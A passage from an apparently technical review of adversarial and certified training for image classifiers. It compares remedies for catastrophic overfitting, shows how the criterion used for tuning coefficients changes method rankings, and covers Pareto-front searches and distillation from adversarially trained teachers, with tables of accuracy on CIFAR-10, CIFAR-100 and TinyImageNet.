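The CIFAR-100 result fits the view that linearity matters more than tight bounds, because ELLE-A permits a steep function as long as it is linear. De Palma, Durand and colleagues suggest that PreActResNet18 may lack the capacity to both keep its bounds tight and remain robust on a harder dataset. On CIFAR-10, they recommend Exp-IBP and ForwAbs as baselines that new remedies should beat.

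### Remedies since 2025

Most newer remedies have not been compared with a certified loss. Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include one, and neither do the comparisons in Pan's paper on weight drift or in Teymourian and colleagues' paper on SORA, their adaptive attack.

The benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs on an 18-layer network, with a running average of the weights and no extra data. Some of its average accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, together with Pan's later result in the same setting, are:

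| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 | 24.86 |
| ELLE | 32.46 | 21.21 |
| NuAT, which penalises differences between outputs on original and attacked images | 50.10 | 14.41 |
| LIET, which removes information about the label during training | 49.99 | 26.64 |
| Pan's method, which resets the weights when robustness drops | 50.45 | 27.15 |
| PGD training with averaged weights | 50.49 | 26.90 |

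Even plain FGSM training reaches 37.28% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, because choosing the best epoch discards the collapsed networks. At this radius, single-step training no longer needs a certified loss to avoid ending with near-zero accuracy under attack, and the best single-step methods are about as robust as PGD training with averaged weights while using half the compute or less. A certified loss would be worthwhile here only if it raised accuracy under attack, but De Palma, Durand and colleagues' strongest results on this type of network are at much larger radii.

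Pan's method is a form of early stopping that lets training continue. After each epoch it measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, and if this is more than eight points below the best so far, it replaces the weights with their running average. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without this safeguard and none did with it. As Pan acknowledges, four successes are weak evidence of reliability, because they are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The result also depends on the threshold. In one run, final accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of eight points and 7.94% with ten, because the reset came an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated. The safeguard doesn't work for plain FGSM, because the average collapses along with the weights.

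Two other methods change the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces FGSM's fixed norm with one that adapts to the gradient, which adds only about 2% overhead. With noise and a consistency term added, the method reaches 49.62% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark's setting. Teymourian and colleagues' SORA adjusts the length of the attack step. It steps as far as 2ε if the gradient hardly changed over the steps in recent batches, and takes a shorter step if the gradient changed a lot, to avoid jumping over a dip in the loss.

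SORA's results also show that single-step training can collapse at a radius of 8/255 on some datasets. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, N-FGSM collapsed at this radius and had only 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for SORA. Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings on all datasets, but found none for N-FGSM that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that ELLE remained robust on PathMNIST but required more computation. The same test would be useful for ForwAbs and Exp-IBP, whose coefficients De Palma, Durand and colleagues had to retune for each dataset and network.

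The collapse also depends on how much of the network is trained. According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM training from scratch on the Caltech256 photo dataset collapsed at 8/255. Using FGSM to fine-tune only the biases of a pretrained network did not cause collapse at any tested radius below 24/255, and fine-tuning small added modules was stable below 16/255. Where a suitable pretrained network is available, fine-tuning it in one of these ways may avoid the collapse without an extra loss term.

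Research on certified training has mostly still aimed for certificates, as in Kaulen and colleagues' 2026 comparison. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) use adversarially trained networks as teachers for certified ones, the reverse of adding a certified loss to make adversarial training more robust. Certified losses have been shown to stop the collapse on CIFAR-10 at large radii, but they are less effective than ELLE-A on CIFAR-100. How they compare with the best remedies of 2025 and 2026 is unknown.

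## How tuning for attack accuracy changes the ranking of methods

A training method with an adjustable coefficient can produce many different networks. Exp-IBP, for example, may produce networks without any certificates at α = 0.005 and networks with thousands at α = 0.5. Researchers try several settings, keep the best one by some measure, and report its accuracy as the method's result. In research on certified training, that measure is usually certified accuracy, so most published accuracies under attack come from networks that were not chosen for resisting attacks.

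The choice of measure can change a ranking even if every reported number is correct. Suppose methods P and Q each have a coefficient with two possible values:

| Method and coefficient | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| P, small | 5% | 39% |
| P, large | 35% | 36% |
| Q, small | 2% | 38% |
| Q, large | 34% | 37% |

When tuned for certificates, both methods use the large value, and Q leads under attack by 37% to 36%. When tuned for accuracy under attack, both use the small value, and P leads by 39% to 38%. The accuracy under attack of a method tuned for certificates is therefore only a lower bound on the best accuracy it could reach under attack with other settings.

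### Exp-IBP at two values of α

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, De Palma, Durand and colleagues tuned Exp-IBP for accuracy under AutoAttack and chose α = 0.005. Five CNN7 networks trained this way averaged 38.44% accuracy under that attack, and IBP certified none of their predictions. The published networks tuned for certificates use much larger coefficients, around 0.5, and the best of them reaches 36.50% under AutoAttack.

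Other changes besides α contributed to the 1.94-point difference. The new networks were trained on N-FGSM, while the published ones were trained on random-start FGSM with a very large step. The new networks also used ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights, instead of a penalty on absolute weights. However, the comparison favours the published result, which is the best of several networks rather than an average.

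N-FGSM without an IBP term averages 37.76 ± 0.30% on the same schedule, so these other changes probably account for most of the difference. Exp-IBP averages 38.44 ± 0.25%, a gain of 0.68 points, or about a third of the total difference. This gain is small but probably real, since the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.

### The long-schedule comparison

These figures come from a larger experiment in which De Palma, Durand and colleagues trained CNN7 for 160 epochs, a schedule common in certified training. They increased the perturbation radius from zero to its final value over the first half of training. All methods started from the initialisation that keeps IBP bounds small, which removes one of the flaws in the earlier experiments on catastrophic overfitting.

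They tuned Exp-IBP and ForwAbs for AutoAttack accuracy on held-out training images, separately for each setting except CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where they reused the coefficients from 24/255 to save computation. N-FGSM supplied the attacks for both methods, but at 24/255 they also tried Exp-IBP with five-step PGD. Pure IBP has no attack and no α to tune. The average accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals over five runs, are:

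| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.43 ± 0.96 | 21.72 ± 0.68 | 16.73 ± 0.43 | 3.78 ± 0.16 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 ± 0.25 | 20.72 ± 1.54 | 14.79 ± 1.61 | 3.25 ± 0.44 |
| Exp-IBP with PGD-5 | – | – | 16.45 ± 1.32 | – |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 ± 0.08 | 17.61 ± 0.38 | 14.39 ± 0.16 | 4.31 ± 0.05 |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 ± 0.65 | 21.13 ± 0.60 | 15.14 ± 0.46 | 6.15 ± 0.16 |
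| PGD-5 | 37.32 ± 0.71 | 18.19 ± 0.32 | 11.47 ± 0.29 | 5.52 ± 0.18 |
| N-FGSM | 37.76 ± 0.30 | 7.13 ± 11.43 | 0.23 ± 0.64 | 0.02 ± 0.06 |

The IBP accuracies of the same networks are:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.02 ± 0.96 | 21.62 ± 0.68 | 16.56 ± 0.42 | 3.67 ± 0.16 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.00 | 20.55 ± 1.45 | 14.74 ± 1.59 | 3.14 ± 0.41 |
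| Exp-IBP with PGD-5 | – | – | 16.34 ± 1.29 | – |
| ForwAbs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.46 ± 0.17 | 0.00 |
| PGD-10, PGD-5 and N-FGSM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, pure IBP ranks first by IBP accuracy but last under attack, almost 11 points behind PGD-10. The bounds don't prove that the PGD-10 networks are more robust, because those networks have no certificates. But to reverse the order, a stronger attack would have to succeed on more than a quarter of the images that the PGD-10 networks still classify correctly under AutoAttack.

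The IBP networks here are unusually weak. In CTBENCH, a tuned IBP network of the same type scored about six points higher on both measures. Even that network would rank last under attack in this comparison, so the weak baseline affects the size of the gap but not the ranking.

**CIFAR-10 at 24/255.** Pure IBP leads on both measures. Its average certified accuracy is 16.56%, while PGD-10 averages 15.14% under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so the IBP networks have the higher average worst-case accuracy on this test set, by at least 1.42 points. A stronger attack could only lower PGD-10's figure and widen the lead. The lead is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation across the five training runs.

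The result is still modest, less than seven points above that of a network that gives every image the same label. The average IBP loss of these networks is 2.22, compared with log 10, about 2.30, for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, IBP's certified accuracy of 21.62% is also higher than PGD-10's 21.13% under attack, so the five IBP networks are provably more robust on average than the five PGD-10 networks on these test images. But the 0.49-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the order could easily change with other random seeds. Exp-IBP might also do better with a coefficient tuned at this radius.

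On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, PGD-10 and PGD-5 have clearly higher accuracy under attack than all the certified methods. The certificates can't confirm this order, but a stronger attack would need to break about 40% of the images that PGD-10 still classifies correctly before its accuracy fell below IBP's certified 3.67%. De Palma, Durand and colleagues attribute the result to the larger number of classes, which makes it harder to combine tight bounds with accuracy under attack. Using PGD-5 as the attack in Exp-IBP didn't help on this dataset.

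### How the best coefficient changes with radius and depth

Tuning for attack accuracy sometimes favours networks with certificates. On the long schedule, it selected α = 0.005 for Exp-IBP at 8/255, where the average IBP loss was about 49,000, far too high for IBP to certify anything. At 24/255, it selected α = 0.75, which gave an average IBP loss of 2.25, and IBP certified almost every image that survived the attack. Using one α for both radii would have misrepresented Exp-IBP at one of them.

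The search also missed better settings. Exp-IBP becomes pure IBP at α = 1, so a search that included this value should have done about as well as pure IBP. Yet Exp-IBP with the chosen α averaged 14.79% on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, compared with 16.73% for pure IBP, and it also did worse on CIFAR-100. De Palma, Durand and colleagues added pure IBP to the comparison after noticing that large values of α worked well.

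Network depth matters too. With the shorter 30-epoch schedule, they compared PreActResNet18, CNN7 and CNN5, a five-layer version of CNN7. All three trained on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, with α tuned separately for each network. Average accuracies under AutoAttack were:

| Network | IBP loss before training | Tuned α | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.02 | 13.67 | 12.92 | 12.39 | 15.83 |
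| CNN7 | 870,000 | 0.2 | 14.50 | 14.98 | 13.29 | 16.03 |
| CNN5 | 11,000 | 0.4 | 15.26 | 14.36 | 12.94 | 15.28 |

PGD-10 ranks first on every network, but its lead over Exp-IBP shrinks from 2.16 points on the deepest to 0.02 on the shallowest. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs swap places twice. The other three methods do best on CNN7, while Exp-IBP does best on CNN5, plausibly because a shallow network starts with tighter bounds, so tightening them further in training reduces accuracy less. Consistent with this, the tuned α is 20 times as large on CNN5 as on PreActResNet18.

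On CNN5, Exp-IBP was significantly more robust than N-FGSM alone, even though N-FGSM didn't suffer catastrophic overfitting there, so preventing it can't explain the gain. But N-FGSM also avoided catastrophic overfitting with CNN7 on CIFAR-100 at 20/255, and there neither Exp-IBP nor ForwAbs improved on N-FGSM at any coefficient tested.

Certified training compared better with PGD training under the longer schedule, mainly because PGD training got worse. On CNN7 at 24/255, PGD-10 fell from 16.03% with the short schedule to 15.14% with the long one, and PGD-5 fell from 13.29% to 11.47%. Exp-IBP rose only from 14.50% to 14.79%, and ForwAbs fell from 14.98% to 14.39%. Besides the number of epochs, the schedules differed in their optimisers and initialisations, and only the long one increased the attack radius gradually.

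This weakens the case for IBP at 24/255. If each method may use the better of its reported schedules, IBP's certified 16.56% should be compared with PGD-10's 16.03% rather than its 15.14%. IBP is still ahead for the networks actually trained, but the margin drops from 1.42 points to 0.53, which is less than two standard errors. IBP does train much faster than PGD-10, because it computes no attacks.

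### The price in standard accuracy

Choosing coefficients by accuracy under attack alone ignores accuracy on unaltered images. For the long-schedule networks, standard accuracies in per cent are:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 39.37 ± 1.51 | 31.65 ± 0.55 | 23.51 ± 2.63 | 7.29 ± 0.61 |
| Exp-IBP | 76.30 ± 0.43 | 31.30 ± 2.13 | 23.03 ± 4.97 | 6.85 ± 1.29 |
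| Exp-IBP with PGD-5 | – | – | 27.32 ± 2.94 | – |
| ForwAbs | 74.26 ± 0.28 | 46.54 ± 0.31 | 30.15 ± 0.37 | 16.85 ± 0.67 |
| PGD-10 | 77.07 ± 0.31 | 58.44 ± 0.24 | 39.99 ± 0.60 | 23.56 ± 0.61 |
| PGD-5 | 79.81 ± 0.38 | 64.07 ± 0.14 | 49.31 ± 0.37 | 28.53 ± 0.46 |
| N-FGSM | 77.28 ± 0.26 | 62.38 ± 9.16 | 57.46 ± 9.60 | 29.07 ± 3.01 |

At 8/255, Exp-IBP with its small α is about one point less accurate than N-FGSM. At 24/255, pure IBP is 1.59 points more accurate than PGD-10 under attack but 16.48 points less accurate on unaltered images, misclassifying more than three quarters of them.

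Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks the classifier. If a share q of the images come from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack and the rest are unaltered, the overall accuracies at 24/255 are

- IBP: 23.51 − 6.78q
- PGD-10: 39.99 − 24.85q

IBP is more accurate only if q is above about 0.91. This threshold would be lower against a stronger attacker, because PGD-10's accuracy under attack has no certified minimum. If that accuracy is really zero, the threshold is about one half.

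De Palma, Durand and colleagues acknowledge the loss of standard accuracy as a limitation and note that tuning to balance it against accuracy under attack could give better compromises. The results for Exp-IBP with PGD-5 suggest this too. At 24/255, its accuracy is 0.28 points lower than pure IBP's under attack and 3.81 points higher on unaltered images, though the intervals overlap on both measures.

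### Narrow searches and weak baselines

Tuning for accuracy under attack can still give a misleading result if the search covers the wrong values. When De Palma, Durand and colleagues first tuned ForwAbs on CNN5, they tried only large coefficients. The best of these gave many certificates but low accuracy under attack at every radius, which suggested that ForwAbs was unsuited to empirical robustness on small networks. Because a very small coefficient had worked well on CNN7, they extended the search and found a much better value, a billion times smaller than the previous best. With it, ForwAbs reached the 14.36% in the table above and beat PGD-5.

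Baselines also need to be chosen carefully. At 8/255, N-FGSM is more accurate under attack than PGD training and every certified method in CTBENCH. SABR slightly outperformed PGD training there but would have trailed N-FGSM by more than 1.5 points.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues suggest that the weight penalty matters, because they used weight decay for adversarial training while CTBENCH penalized absolute weights. But this can't be the whole explanation. Alessandro De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* also penalized absolute weights, and its CNN7 network trained with PGD-10 reached 41.62% under AutoAttack. Three papers have therefore reported 35.93%, 40.14% and 41.62% for PGD training on the same type of network. This spread of almost six points is far larger than the 0.68 points that Exp-IBP adds to N-FGSM. EDAC, the newer form of adversarial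 training in CTBENCH, reached 42.48%, more than any method in the long-schedule comparison.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos compare methods by their Pareto fronts for standard and certified accuracy instead of choosing one network to represent each method. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, a network with 80% standard and 63% certified accuracy and one with 78% and 64% can both be on the front, but a network with 77% and 62% can't be, because the other two are better on both measures.

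The searches for these fronts used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. Each method got three searches of 100 training runs on each benchmark. The searches varied the optimiser, learning rate, length of the training phases, penalties, training radius and attack settings, together with each method's own coefficients. They excluded extreme trade-offs, such as networks with less than 25% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

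Verifying every network with branch and bound would have taken too long, so the search used the certified accuracy from faster verifiers. α,β-CROWN checked only a selection of the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. These checks still took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP at 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds would have cut the time to 208 hours and given the same front.

The table below compares the results of CTBENCH, which tuned for certified accuracy alone, with points that Kaulen and colleagues chose from their fronts. Each entry gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

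| Setting | Method | CTBENCH | Pareto search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
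| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The search narrowed the gap between the older and newer methods on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP was 11.22 points behind MTL-IBP in standard accuracy and 7.30 points behind in certified accuracy before the search, and about 3.5 points behind in both afterward. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and none is far ahead anywhere along it. But on TinyImageNet, the newer methods gained more from the search than IBP did, and MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy grew from 7.91 to 9.07 points.

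Some of the older methods' improvement comes from restoring a feature that later work dropped. Gowal and colleagues trained on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the IBP loss, and gradually moved the weight to the IBP loss. Later researchers mostly used the IBP loss alone. In the new searches, the weight on the ordinary loss was among the most important settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

Using fast verifiers in the search could still put some methods at a disadvantage. Kaulen and colleagues compared the ranking of settings under CROWN, a fast verifier, with the final ranking after branch and bound. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.76 but was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. MTL-IBP relies heavily on strong verifiers at this radius, so the search may have missed some of its best settings.

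### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's custom and tuned on the test set in their main experiments, though they call the practice "clearly problematic". To measure its effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images for tuning, then evaluated the selected networks on the test set. Every front from the repeated searches at 2/255, and nearly every one at 8/255, was worse than the corresponding front tuned on the test set.

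They conclude that earlier papers substantially overstated how well certified networks perform on new images. Some overstatement is expected, because the best of 300 results on the same images is partly the best by chance. Its size is harder to interpret, because the networks in the second search may have trained on only the remaining 80% of the images, which would account for some of their lower accuracy.

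A search can also pick settings that did well only because of a lucky training run. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, some settings on the front were worse on average than others on both measures. The standard deviations reached 0.5 points, so the researchers treat only larger differences from earlier results as meaningful.

The study did not optimise accuracy under attack, so its fronts don't show which method is best by that measure. It reports attack results only in a check that its software reproduces published settings. In this check, at 2/255, MTL-IBP had higher accuracy under attack than CROWN-IBP (68.76% against 57.82%) but lower accuracy certified by CROWN (50.09% against 53.97%). A search with accuracy under attack as a third objective would keep settings such as α = 0.005 for Exp-IBP at 8/255, which a search for certificates discards.

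### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Other researchers try to raise both accuracies in one network through knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly by imitating an already trained "teacher". In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, the teacher is a CNN7 trained on ten-step PGD, and the student is another CNN7 trained with a certified loss.

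The student imitates the teacher's features, which are the values just before the last layer. Let t_i be the teacher's value for feature i on the unaltered image and s_i the student's value on the attacked image. IBP bounds the student's value between l_i and u_i. The extra loss, called CC-Dist when combined with CC-IBP, uses the two mixtures

p_i = (1 − α) s_i + α l_i and q_i = (1 − α) s_i + α u_i,

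and adds up the larger of (p_i − t_i)² and (q_i − t_i)² over all features. At α = 0 this compares the teacher only with the student's response to the attack. At α = 1 it is an upper bound on the squared distance from the teacher anywhere in the box. With t = 2, s = 1.5, l = 0, u = 6 and α = 0.1, the mixtures are 1.35 and 1.95, and the loss is 0.65², or about 0.42. With α = 1 the loss is 16.

Averages over six runs, in per cent, with the accuracy of one teacher under AutoAttack for comparison, are:

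| Setting | CC-IBP: under attack | CC-IBP: certified | CC-Dist: under attack | CC-Dist: certified | Teacher: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.03 | 63.51 | 70.62 | 64.43 | 73.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.06 | 34.89 | 36.40 | 35.05 | 41.62 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.00 | 26.45 | 32.30 | 27.61 | 34.17 |
| Downscaled ImageNet, 1/255 | 16.75 | 13.56 | 18.35 | 14.12 | 25.34 |

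In every setting except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher raised certified accuracy and raised accuracy under attack even more. Standard accuracy rose in all four settings, by 1 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gains in the two robustness measures are within the confidence intervals, and distillation didn't noticeably help SABR or MTL-IBP either. The CC-Dist networks at this radius are still less accurate under attack than networks trained with N-FGSM alone. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at large radii.

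The students also have far more certificates than their teachers. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, branch and bound certified 64.4% for the student and 1.2% for the teacher at 2/255, and 35.8% and 0.0% at 8/255. The TinyImageNet teacher is an exception, with certificates for 17.4% of the first 500 test images, far more than one would expect from CTBENCH's ten-image test of adversarially trained networks.

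*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents a simpler method, AD-CERT, in which the student imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead of its features. The loss is

L = (1 − α) KL(teacher on x, student on x_adv) + α L_IBP,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Minimising this term is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as the target instead of the correct label. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the term stops pushing once the student gives "cat" 0.7 on the attacked image and matches the other classes too. The IBP term still uses the correct label. In experiments with a common setup, this kind of distillation gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy than a robust form of feature distillation.

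Distillation adds a coefficient, β, that weights the imitation term, and the choice of β can favour either accuracy under attack or certified accuracy. In the CC-Dist experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy under attack rose steadily with β, while certified accuracy peaked at an intermediate value and then fell. The peak came at a smaller β with the weaker verifiers, IBP and CROWN, than with branch and bound. Tuning for accuracy under attack would therefore select a larger β than tuning for certified accuracy, and the gap would be wider with a weaker verifier.
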